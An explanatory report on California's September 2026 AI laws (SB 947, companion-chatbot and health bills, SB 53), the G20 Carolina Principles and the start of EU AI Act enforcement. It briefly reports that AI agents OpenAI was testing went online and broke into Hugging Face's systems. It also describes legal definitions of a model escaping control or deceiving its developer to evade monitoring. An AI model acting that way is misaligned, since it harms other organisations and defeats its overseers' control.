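# California's thirty AI bills, the G20 call for lighter AI rules, and EU AI Act enforcement in September 2026

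## What happened in Sacramento, Chapel Hill and Brussels

Between the start of August and the first days of September 2026, California, the G20 and the European Union (EU) each acted on artificial intelligence (AI). In Sacramento, the California Legislature passed a large group of AI bills for Governor Gavin Newsom to sign or reject. Ministers of the G20, a forum of major economies, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and agreed on the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text backed by the United States that favours existing law over new rules for AI and other emerging technologies. In Brussels, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, began to enforce the EU's 2024 AI Act.

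The California votes and the G20 meeting fell within three days. The EU's enforcement powers had started a month earlier, and Newsom had until the end of September to decide on the bills.

### The order of events

Europe moved first. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. These models can do many kinds of task, and companies can build them into many products.

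The duties on providers of these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to enforce them for the first twelve months, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Yicai article by 高 (2026). The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026, while the duties stayed the same. Some other rules first took effect that day, requiring chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI and deepfakes to carry a label.

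Three weeks later the AI Office used its powers by sending requests for information, which are formal written demands for documents or answers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, had confirmed that the Commission had used the new powers for the first time that week. The questions dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

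Some of the confusion over dates may have started at the Commission's midday briefing on 1 September, the day the G20 meeting opened. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the Commission confirmed the requests there. The post is weak evidence for this detail, and Virkkunen's interview was already six days old, but anyone who first heard of the requests that day would naturally have dated them to September.

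The California Legislature's *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026) set 31 August as the last day for each house to pass bills, after two weeks devoted almost entirely to floor sessions. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, reports that "dozens" of AI and privacy bills passed that day but gives no exact count. They were a small share of the 1,160 bills of every kind that lawmakers sent to the governor, as counted in CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto?* (2026).

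Not all of those bills reached Newsom's desk that night. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) for 31 August and 1 September lists bills that had passed their final vote and then gone to "engrossing and enrolling", where staff prepare the official text for the governor. Staff in Sacramento were still doing this work while ministers gathered in Chapel Hill.

The U.S. Department of Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the G20 meeting on 1 and 2 September. On the second day, the department's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) announced two texts: a general ministerial statement and the Carolina Principles.

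Newsom signed the first of the AI bills, including two on companion chatbots, on 10 September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 15 September 2026). He was still signing bills on 30 September, the day of his deadline.

The European and American events had a common background, though nobody coordinated their dates. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents being tested had gone onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI software. Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation* presented that incident as background to the Chapel Hill meeting, and Euractiv noted that the Commission's first requests came only weeks after a run of security failures at large AI laboratories.

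### How a California bill becomes law

California's legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. A member of either house introduces a bill, committees examine and often amend it, and the full house votes. The other house then repeats the process. A bill ordinarily needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, a bare majority of each house, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. Bills that spend money or take effect immediately ordinarily need 27 and 54.

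If the second house changes a bill, the first must agree to the changes. If it refuses, a joint committee of three senators and three Assembly members looks for a compromise. This is why so much happens on the last day. SB 574, a bill about attorneys and arbitrators, passed the Assembly on 31 August and went straight back to the Senate, which accepted the amendments 39–0 and sent the bill for enrolling.

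The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or do nothing, in which case it still becomes law. *Bills (AB/SB)* (1998), the California Department of General Services' entry in the state's administrative manual, contrasts this with the federal "pocket veto", which lets a president kill a bill by leaving it unsigned once Congress has adjourned. California's governor has no pocket veto. Wick (2026), in *Gavin Newsom's big September test*, pointed out that doing nothing would be a poor choice for a governor with presidential ambitions, since opponents could easily use it in advertisements.

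For most of the year, California's governor has 12 days to act on a bill after receiving it. In 2026, the deadline was 30 September for bills that the legislature passed before 1 September and the governor had on or after that date. This longer limit applied to every AI bill passed on the last day of the session.

The California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* says the Legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote in both houses. The timing made this harder in 2026. The houses went into their final recess after 31 August and the session formally expired on 30 November, so lawmakers would have had to return to Sacramento to override a September veto.

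Most new statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year, in this case 2027. An urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote, takes effect immediately. WilmerHale found that state agencies and the attorney general handle almost all enforcement of the 2026 AI and privacy bills, and that one chatbot law also lets a harmed child or a parent sue.

In these laws, an automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation that someone uses to make a decision about a person, such as whether to dismiss a worker. An independent audit is a check of a developer's safety practices by an outside body other than the regulator. Under California law, a frontier developer is a company that trains models using more than a set amount of computation.

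### What the G20 is and what its statements bind

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and its national leaders first met in 2008. *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?*, by Sunny K S, counts 21 members despite the name: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The countries are Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

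The EU has its own seat in the G20, alongside its member states Germany, France and Italy. The Commission, which enforces the AI Act, therefore belongs to the forum that agreed the Carolina Principles. Virkkunen announced the Commission's first requests for information in late August and was giving interviews about the G20 agreement a week later.

California is not a member of the G20, had no vote on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) and is not a party to them. The preamble mentions "all levels of government", which includes states and provinces, but the ministers were describing what they think good policy requires and could not impose it on a state legislature. The principles are also not US federal law, so they cannot trigger preemption, the rule by which valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

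The G20 has no founding charter or permanent secretariat. Its presidency rotates each year, and the host country organises the meetings, sets the priorities and invites the guests. The United States held the presidency in 2026 and focused on lighter regulation and new technology. A host can choose the subject and supply the first draft, but it still needs consensus, so the final wording tends to be noncommittal. Each list of actions in the Carolina Principles begins with "We aim to", and the preamble calls on members to make their own policies and preserve their national sovereignty.

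The ministerial statement is a political commitment. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, describes the guidelines as non-binding. No court hears complaints about violations, and members face no penalty for ignoring them. A government can still quote the text to another government that signed up to it, which makes it of some use in trade talks and diplomacy.

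Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that all of the G20 nations had endorsed the principles. China and Russia did, but South Africa, a founding member, was not invited to the American events. President Donald Trump boycotted South Africa's G20 in 2025 and then disinvited the country from the US one, as Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) recounts. The G20's ministerial statement (2026) represents the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", so it is best read as a consensus of the members present.

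The principles next go to the G20's leaders, who are due to meet at Trump's golf resort in Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December 2026. Formal adoption by the leaders would give the principles more political weight but would not make them legally binding.

### What an EU regulation does

The EU AI Act is a regulation, which in EU law means a statute that applies directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. (A directive, the other main type of EU law, sets a result and leaves each country to write the rules that achieve it.) A company can therefore read its obligations in the Act itself. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they offer AI systems on the European market.

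Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine for breaches by providers of general-purpose models as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with sales of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

A company's duties under the Act depend on what it makes. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a system. A high-risk system, by contrast, is AI used for a purpose the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit or policing. The model behind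 a chatbot and a bank's credit-scoring tool therefore fall under different parts of the Act.

They also have different regulators. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and AI systems built on a model from the same provider. National market surveillance authorities in the member states supervise most other systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

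The Act takes effect in stages, and only some of it began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output. A new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect the same day. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products that other EU safety law already regulates.

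### What each government wants from AI policy

California's lawmakers want enforceable rules against particular harms, especially to children, workers and consumers, and Newsom has made AI "guardrails" a theme of his last year in office. The Trump administration wants faster growth and adoption, and would rely mostly on existing law and companies' own precautions rather than new AI rules. The EU wants one set of safety and transparency rules across its market. It believes that managing AI's risks will also help Europe lead in the technology, as the European Commission says on its *AI Act* page.

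## What the California bills require and which became law

The figure of thirty AI bills has no clear source. VinciWorks' *California’s AI rulebook just got bigger. The world is watching* (2026), an article from a company that sells compliance training, reports that "around 30" passed but does not identify who counted them. It also cites a smaller tally of 16 AI bills and eight privacy bills.

The figure of thirty bills may come from an earlier stage of the session. AESOP Academy (2026) cites a count of 30 active AI bills at the end of May by the Transparency Coalition, a group that tracks AI legislation. Nearly all of them had passed their first house by the 29 May deadline but still had to pass the second.

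Counts of the AI bills passed by the end of the session vary. On 1 September, Miller (2026) reported "more than 20" in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*. MultiState's newsletter on state AI law, *Weekly Updates* (2026), reported that lawmakers considered 96 AI-related bills and that fewer than half, at most 47, passed both houses.

Thirty is a reasonable round number for California's bills on AI and related subjects, but too high for bills about AI itself. Sixteen of the bills in the table below have rules specifically about AI, automated decisions, chatbots or AI-generated content. Newsom also signed a second law on companion chatbots, a law on AI training at public colleges and at least one on watermarks and labels, which makes about 20. Nine bills on related subjects bring the total close to 30: five on privacy, two on children's use of online services,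 one on workplace bathrooms and one on gene synthesis.

### The main bills by subject

The table names a bill's author where the record is clear, and its last column gives the furthest step confirmed for each bill.

| Subject | Bill | Main duty | Furthest confirmed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | SB 947 (McNerney) | Employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone | Signed 30 September |
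| Work | SB 951 | Employers must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Signed 30 September |
| Work | AB 1883 (Bryan) | Limits AI tools that read workers' emotions or collect neural data | Signed 30 September |
| Work | AB 1331 (Elhawary) | Restricts surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, with or without AI | Signed 30 September |
| Chatbots and children | SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots must assess risks to children and undergo child safety audits | Signed 10 September |
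| Chatbots and children | SB 867 | Bans companion chatbots in toys | Passed both houses |
| Chatbots | AB 1609 | Sets rules for large companies' customer service chatbots | Passed both houses |
| Online platforms | AB 1709 | Bans addictive features for users under 16 | Signed 10 September |
| Online platforms | AB 2246 | Replaces the state's design code for online services that children use | Signed 10 September |
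| Advertising | SB 1050 | Advertisers must disclose synthetic performers | Signed |
| Advertising and media | SB 1111 | Extends impersonation laws to digital replicas of real people | Signed 30 September |
| Health care | AB 1979 | AI may not independently do clinical work that requires a licence | Probably signed 30 September |
| Health care | SB 503 | Developers must try to find and reduce bias in clinical decision tools | Signed 30 September |
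| Health care | AB 2575 | Protects health workers who override a clinical decision tool | Passed both houses |
| Health care | SB 903 | Bans psychotherapy by companion chatbot | Passed both houses |
| Lawyers and arbitrators | SB 574 | Lawyers may not hand core legal work over to AI | Signed 30 September |
| Public meetings | SB 1159 (Cabaldon) | Sets rules on AI in government proceedings | Signed 30 September |
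| AI audits | SB 813 (McNerney) | Sets criteria for independent verification organisations | Signed 9 September |
| AI audits | AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) | Creates a state register of AI auditors | Signed 9 September |
| Biological safety | AB 1864 (Berman) | Gene synthesis companies must check their customers and orders | Signed 30 September |
| Privacy | AB 1542 | Would have restricted the sale and sharing of sensitive personal information | Vetoed |

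GovTech reported that lawmakers had also sent Newsom bills with "new hoops for big data centers to clear", and CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026) lists data centres among the subjects of the new laws. The table omits these measures because they regulate the buildings that house computers, regardless of what the computers run.

### The No Robo Bosses Act

SB 947 follows a similar bill, SB 7, which both houses passed in 2025 and Newsom vetoed, according to Crowell & Moring's law firm briefing *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026.

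The No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 became narrower in the legislature. According to *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the original bill would have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do, and required "independent verification" of a system's output. The general ban on prediction was gone by final passage, and the office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) mentions only "human oversight and verification".

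The Assembly passed the bill 53–14 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 28–10 the next day. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies from 1 July 2027.

It covers private employers of any size, state and local government, and labour contractors. It covers the University of California only if the university's governing board agrees. It defines an automated decision system as any computation from machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation, helps or replaces human judgement, and materially affects people. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases. A table of sales figures would therefore not count, but a program that uses those figures to rank staff for dismissal probably would.

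#### Relying solely and relying primarily

An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who carries out the system's recommendation to dismiss someone without any human judgement breaks the law.

An employer may rely primarily on such a system, but a person must first corroborate the result, and the employee must then receive written notice. Neither duty applies if the system's output played only a minor part in the decision.

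The act does not define "solely" or "primarily", so it is unclear when a system's role counts as primary rather than minor. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A cautious employer will therefore probably do the human check whenever a score played any real part in the decision.

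These duties cover only discipline and dismissal. Other states have started with hiring. According to MultiState, from January 2027 Colorado will require employers to give notice when they use automated tools in hiring, and from October 2027 Connecticut will require disclosure to applicants.

#### What the human reviewer has to do

The employer must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision by checking it against evidence, which can include supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision.

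The reviewer may also rely on the data the system used, which weakens the check. If a faulty scanner recorded too few items and the software calculated a low score from those records, a reviewer who looked only at the same records would agree with the score. The act allows this, although a careful reviewer would also look at evidence that didn't come from the scanner. The "independent verification" in the original proposal might have ruled it out.

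#### The notice and the employee's data

The employer must give the notice when it tells the employee of the decision. The notice must be a separate, plainly worded document in the language the employer normally uses with its staff. The employer can send it by email or as a link.

The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on an automated decision system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a person to contact, explain the employee's right to a description of the data, and state that the employer may not retaliate against anyone for using these rights.

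If the employee asks, the employer must give a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used. The employer must remove details that identify customers or other employees. The act does not require the employer to hand over the software or explain how it weighs the data.

#### The ban on predicting and punishing the use of rights

A separate rule forbids employers from using a system to "[p]redict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". It applies to any adverse action, so dismissing a worker or cutting their shifts could break it. A human check does not make such a use lawful.

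The rule covers an employer that predicts which workers are likely to file injury claims and then cuts their hours. Because of the word "and," it does not clearly cover an employer that makes the prediction but does nothing with it, which the original bill would have banned. Tobey and colleagues still call the provision unique and broadly worded, because it extends beyond employment law to a worker's legal rights in general.

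The act also prohibits employers from using a system to break labour, safety or civil rights law, or to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or religion.

#### An example from a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse uses software to score its workers on how many items they scan each hour. The software recommends dismissal for anyone who scores below 80 for three weeks in a row. Maria scores 74, 71 and 76, so the software recommends dismissing her.

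If the software sends the dismissal letter automatically, the warehouse has relied solely on the system and broken the law. It would still be breaking the law if a manager just clicked "approve" on the whole list, because the manager would have corroborated nothing.

Suppose instead that the manager opens Maria's file. Her supervisor's evaluations are good, and maintenance records show that her scanner was broken for several shifts. The score is misleading, so the warehouse may not use it to dismiss her.

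The records might equally support the score. If the scanner worked properly and her supervisor had already warned her about slow work, the warehouse could dismiss her. It would have to give her the separate notice when it told her of the dismissal, and she could ask for a description of the scanning data behind her score.

California already bars employers from punishing a worker for missing a quota that leaves no time to use the bathroom, including reasonable time to walk there, according to a California Senate committee's analysis of SB 947. SB 947 forbids using a system to violate other labour laws, so if Maria's score fell because of such breaks, corroborating it would not help the warehouse.

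If Maria complained, the warehouse would have to prove that it had followed the rules or that the score was not the main reason it fired her. Punishing her for complaining would be another violation.

#### Enforcement and exceptions

The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations, order temporary relief and bring a civil case. Public prosecutors can also sue. The act's enforcement sections don't give workers the right to sue, although GovBuddy's summary says they can.

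The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large employer. If each unlawful dismissal counted as one violation, 200 dismissals would cost $100,000. Civil cases are probably the greater risk, because the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor can also ask for a court order, punitive damages and legal fees.

A union contract can replace the act's rules if it waives them explicitly, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from "algorithmic management". The act also makes an exception where federal law or a binding federal contract on aircraft development, defence, space or national security requires the use of a system. Cities and counties can still pass stronger rules.

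#### The employers' case and the sponsors' case

CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, led the opposition. According to WilmerHale, it argued that the bill had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" and that employers would struggle to comply. The objection to undefined standards is fair for "primarily", which the bill doesn't define even though the review and notice duties depend on it. The definition of an automated decision system is also broad enough to cover fairly simple scoring software.

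McNerney's side said that employers were adopting these systems to raise productivity and save money, and that workers needed a human check to prevent abuses. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, also argued for human oversight.

The final text of SB 947 limits the burden on employers in some ways. One notice under the bill satisfies any substantially similar notice rule in another state law, although businesses under California's main privacy law must still follow the privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions. Employers also have nine months between the signing and the start date to identify which systems produce scores that lead to discipline.

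### Layoffs and workplace surveillance

SB 951 requires employers to give 60 days' notice of AI-related layoffs that affect 50 or more employees, according to MultiState. LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026) shows that the bill amends the part of the Labor Code on mass layoffs and that the Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 10. California already required advance notice of mass layoffs, so the main change is that employers must disclose AI's part in them.

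It will be hard to decide when AI caused a layoff. A company that buys AI software and then cuts staff may also have lost customers or moved work elsewhere, and its managers may honestly disagree about the main reason. Even so, the notices could give the state some evidence about layoffs caused by AI, which are usually estimated from surveys and guesses. Newsom's office said the worker laws build on a May 2026 executive order about preparing workers and businesses for disruption from AI.

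AB 1883 forbids workplace surveillance tools that use AI to recognise or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect their neural data, meaning data from the brain or nervous system. Tobey and colleagues note an exception for tools that an employer uses "to ensure safety". A device that detects whether a lorry driver is falling asleep might qualify, but software that rates how cheerful a shop assistant sounds would be less likely to.

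AB 1331 restricts surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, whether or not they use AI. Unions backed it as part of the same group of bills, which helps explain why some counts of AI bills include it.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are designed to build emotional relationships with their users. California passed its first law on them, SB 243, in 2025. The law requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and lets people sue if a violation harms them.

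A stricter bill that year, AB 1064, would have banned companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. Newsom vetoed it. According to DLA Piper (2025), Newsom wrote in his veto message that the prohibitions were so broad they might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots, and he promised to work with lawmakers in 2026 to build on SB 243.

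His concern had a technical basis. A chatbot can produce so many different replies that a company could hardly show in advance that harmful ones were not foreseeable. The simplest way to comply would have been to bar children from using the chatbot.

SB 1119, which its supporters call Adam's Law, allows children to use companion chatbots but requires operators to look for risks, reduce them and let outsiders check their work. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

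The law adds age verification, so the operator must first find out which users are children. It must then carry out and document a "comprehensive risk assessment" of how its product could harm them. For an app with many 14-year-old users, the assessment might cover replies about self-harm, sexual conversations and growing dependence on the chatbot.

Next, the operator must reduce those risks. Unusually, the law requires a default limit on how long a child can chat, so a parent does not have to set one. An independent auditor then checks whether the operator has complied with the law. Tobey and colleagues say no other US state requires either the child risk assessment or the independent child safety audit.

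Families can also sue under this law, but WilmerHale notes that the child must have suffered "an actual harm". That condition should prevent lawsuits over missed paperwork, such as a late audit, if no child was hurt.

MultiState counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Most require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI, have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and give minors extra protection. The California law goes further by requiring an outside auditor to check whether the protections exist and work.

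SB 867 would keep companion chatbots out of toys. New York lawmakers passed a similar measure, a five-year moratorium on AI toys, in June. AB 1609 would set rules for customer service chatbots, but only at private businesses with more than $500 million in annual national revenue.

### Children's use of online platforms

SB 1119 was one of 13 laws on children and technology that Newsom signed on 10 September, according to *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026). Many of the 13 concern social media and other online services, which is another reason counts of AI bills differ.

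AB 1709, which became law, forbids certain social media features for users under 16, including personalised feeds and videos that play automatically. Platforms must take reasonable measures to keep those features away from children, and a new e-Safety Advisory Commission will advise the state. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described the law as a ban on such platforms for teenagers.

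The law's main rule does not mention AI, but it affects AI because the software that selects posts for a personalised feed usually uses machine learning. A platform could comply by showing younger users posts in chronological order, without predicting which ones will hold their attention.

AB 2246 repeals the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act and replaces it with what WilmerHale calls a similar but stricter framework for protecting children's data. VinciWorks describes the new standard as broader and focused on preventing harm from services that children are likely to use.

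### Advertising, deepfakes and labels

SB 1050 requires a clear disclosure when an advertisement prominently features a "synthetic performer". The term means a digital human who is made at least partly with generative AI and is not recognisable as a particular real person. New York already had such a law, but California's also covers audio, so a radio advertisement with an invented AI voice would need a disclosure in California but not in New York.

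SB 1111 amends two existing laws against unauthorised impersonation so that they clearly cover digital replicas of real people. An advertiser that creates a fake video of an actor recommending its product could break this law even if it tells viewers that the video is AI-generated, because disclosure does not replace the actor's consent.

Other laws in the 30 September package concern how to tell where content came from. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks, better access to the metadata that shows whether AI or a person made a file, and changes to the AI Transparency Act, a state law from 2024. The ban closes a gap, since a watermark does little good if anyone who shares the image may lawfully remove it.

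### Health care

Four health bills address who is responsible when software takes part in treatment. AB 1979 would stop providers from using AI to independently perform clinical work that state law reserves for licensed professionals. It would also bar AI from advising unlicensed staff to do that work. A clinic could let software suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, but could not have a receptionist pass the software's diagnosis to a patient.

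The bill also requires licensed providers to keep their independent judgement when they use clinical decision tools. The governor's summary of the laws he signed on 30 September includes a very similar rule, which suggests that AB 1979 was among them.

SB 503 requires developers of these tools to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce foreseeable biased effects. If a tool recommended less follow-up care for one group of patients because its training data under-represented them, the developer could not rely on the hospital to discover the problem.

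AB 2575 would protect a health worker's choice to override a software tool or accept its advice, and would prevent developers and hospitals from using that choice as a defence in court. For example, if a nurse followed a tool's recommendation of the wrong dose and the patient was harmed, the developer could not escape a lawsuit by arguing that the nurse was free to ignore the tool.

SB 903 would ban companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots or claiming that a chatbot is a therapist. Licensed professionals could still use AI but would have to review and approve its output for tasks such as therapeutic decisions, screening and judging a patient's mental state.

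### Lawyers and public meetings

SB 574 forbids lawyers from delegating core legal work, such as drafting briefs or giving legal judgement, entirely to AI. A lawyer can still use AI for a first draft but remains responsible for the result. MultiState describes California's regulation of lawyers' AI use as the first of its kind in the country.

Another law in the package requires public comments at local government meetings to come from real people. The rule appears to be in SB 1159, by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) lists as approved by Newsom on 30 September. Generative AI makes it easy to send a city council hundreds of different comments that seem to come from different residents, and councillors have few ways to tell how many people sent them.

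### The September signings and vetoes

On 9 September, Newsom signed the first of the bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern independent audits of AI developers. He signed the 13 laws on children and technology the next day, but left the labour bills until his 30 September deadline.

Unions had been preparing for that decision since the start of the year. They asked Newsom to sign nine AI bills and warned that his choices would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The seven included SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331 and AB 1883.

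Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, welcomed the signed laws but said the state still needed to regulate AI in health care and require human oversight. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice causes her trouble with software that scores her empathy. She called the signed laws "a big win" but was unhappy about the vetoes.

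It was unclear whether the new laws would help Newsom politically. The AFL-CIO, the national union federation, praised them but said it was too early to discuss an endorsement.

Newsom also vetoed AB 1542, a privacy bill that would have stopped businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information unless the consumer deliberately started the exchange. It was the only veto among the privacy, AI and advertising bills in *California Legislation* (2026), a list of final outcomes by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

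Along with the 30 September package, Newsom signed executive order N-10-26, which declares that the permanent name for artificial intelligence in California is "Artificial Intelligence". His office described the order as "declaring the obvious" and joked in the announcement that "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House". The order was mainly a jab at the Trump administration, and his office described no new duties for companies. A different order that month, on independent verification, had more practical effect because it brought forward the state's timetable for setting up the new system to May 2027.

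## What California asks of developers of the most advanced models

Most of the AI laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 govern how businesses and public bodies use AI. California's main rules for developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models come from an earlier law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

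No known bill from the 2026 session amended SB 53. The two audit laws from that session, SB 813 and AB 1405, do not change SB 53's duties.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computer operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, sets both thresholds.

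The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other significant changes. If a company used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and SB 53 would apply.

A frontier developer with too little revenue to count as large has fewer duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the section on fines applies only to large frontier developers.

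The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions.

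### The safety framework

Every large frontier developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. The framework explains how the company finds and reduces catastrophic risks.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

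- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Harm from information that is already public in a similar form does not count, nor does a fall in a company's share price.

The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before release. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The framework must also address the risk from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

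The law does not set a minimum level of safety. If a company's framework promises that it will not release a model until outside biologists have tested it, releasing the model without those tests would break the law. A violation would be much harder to prove if the framework promised only to "consider expert advice". A company can weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

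### Reports on new models

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that already publishes this information in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, does not need to write a separate report.

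Models can cause harm before release, so large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential.

Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe and justify the redactions. They must keep the full versions for five years.

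### Incident reports and their deadlines

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

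If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, the developer would therefore have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

The public cannot obtain the incident reports under California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not name the companies.

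### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report but does not have to be right. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower protections.

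Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

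A large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

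### The two audit laws of September 2026

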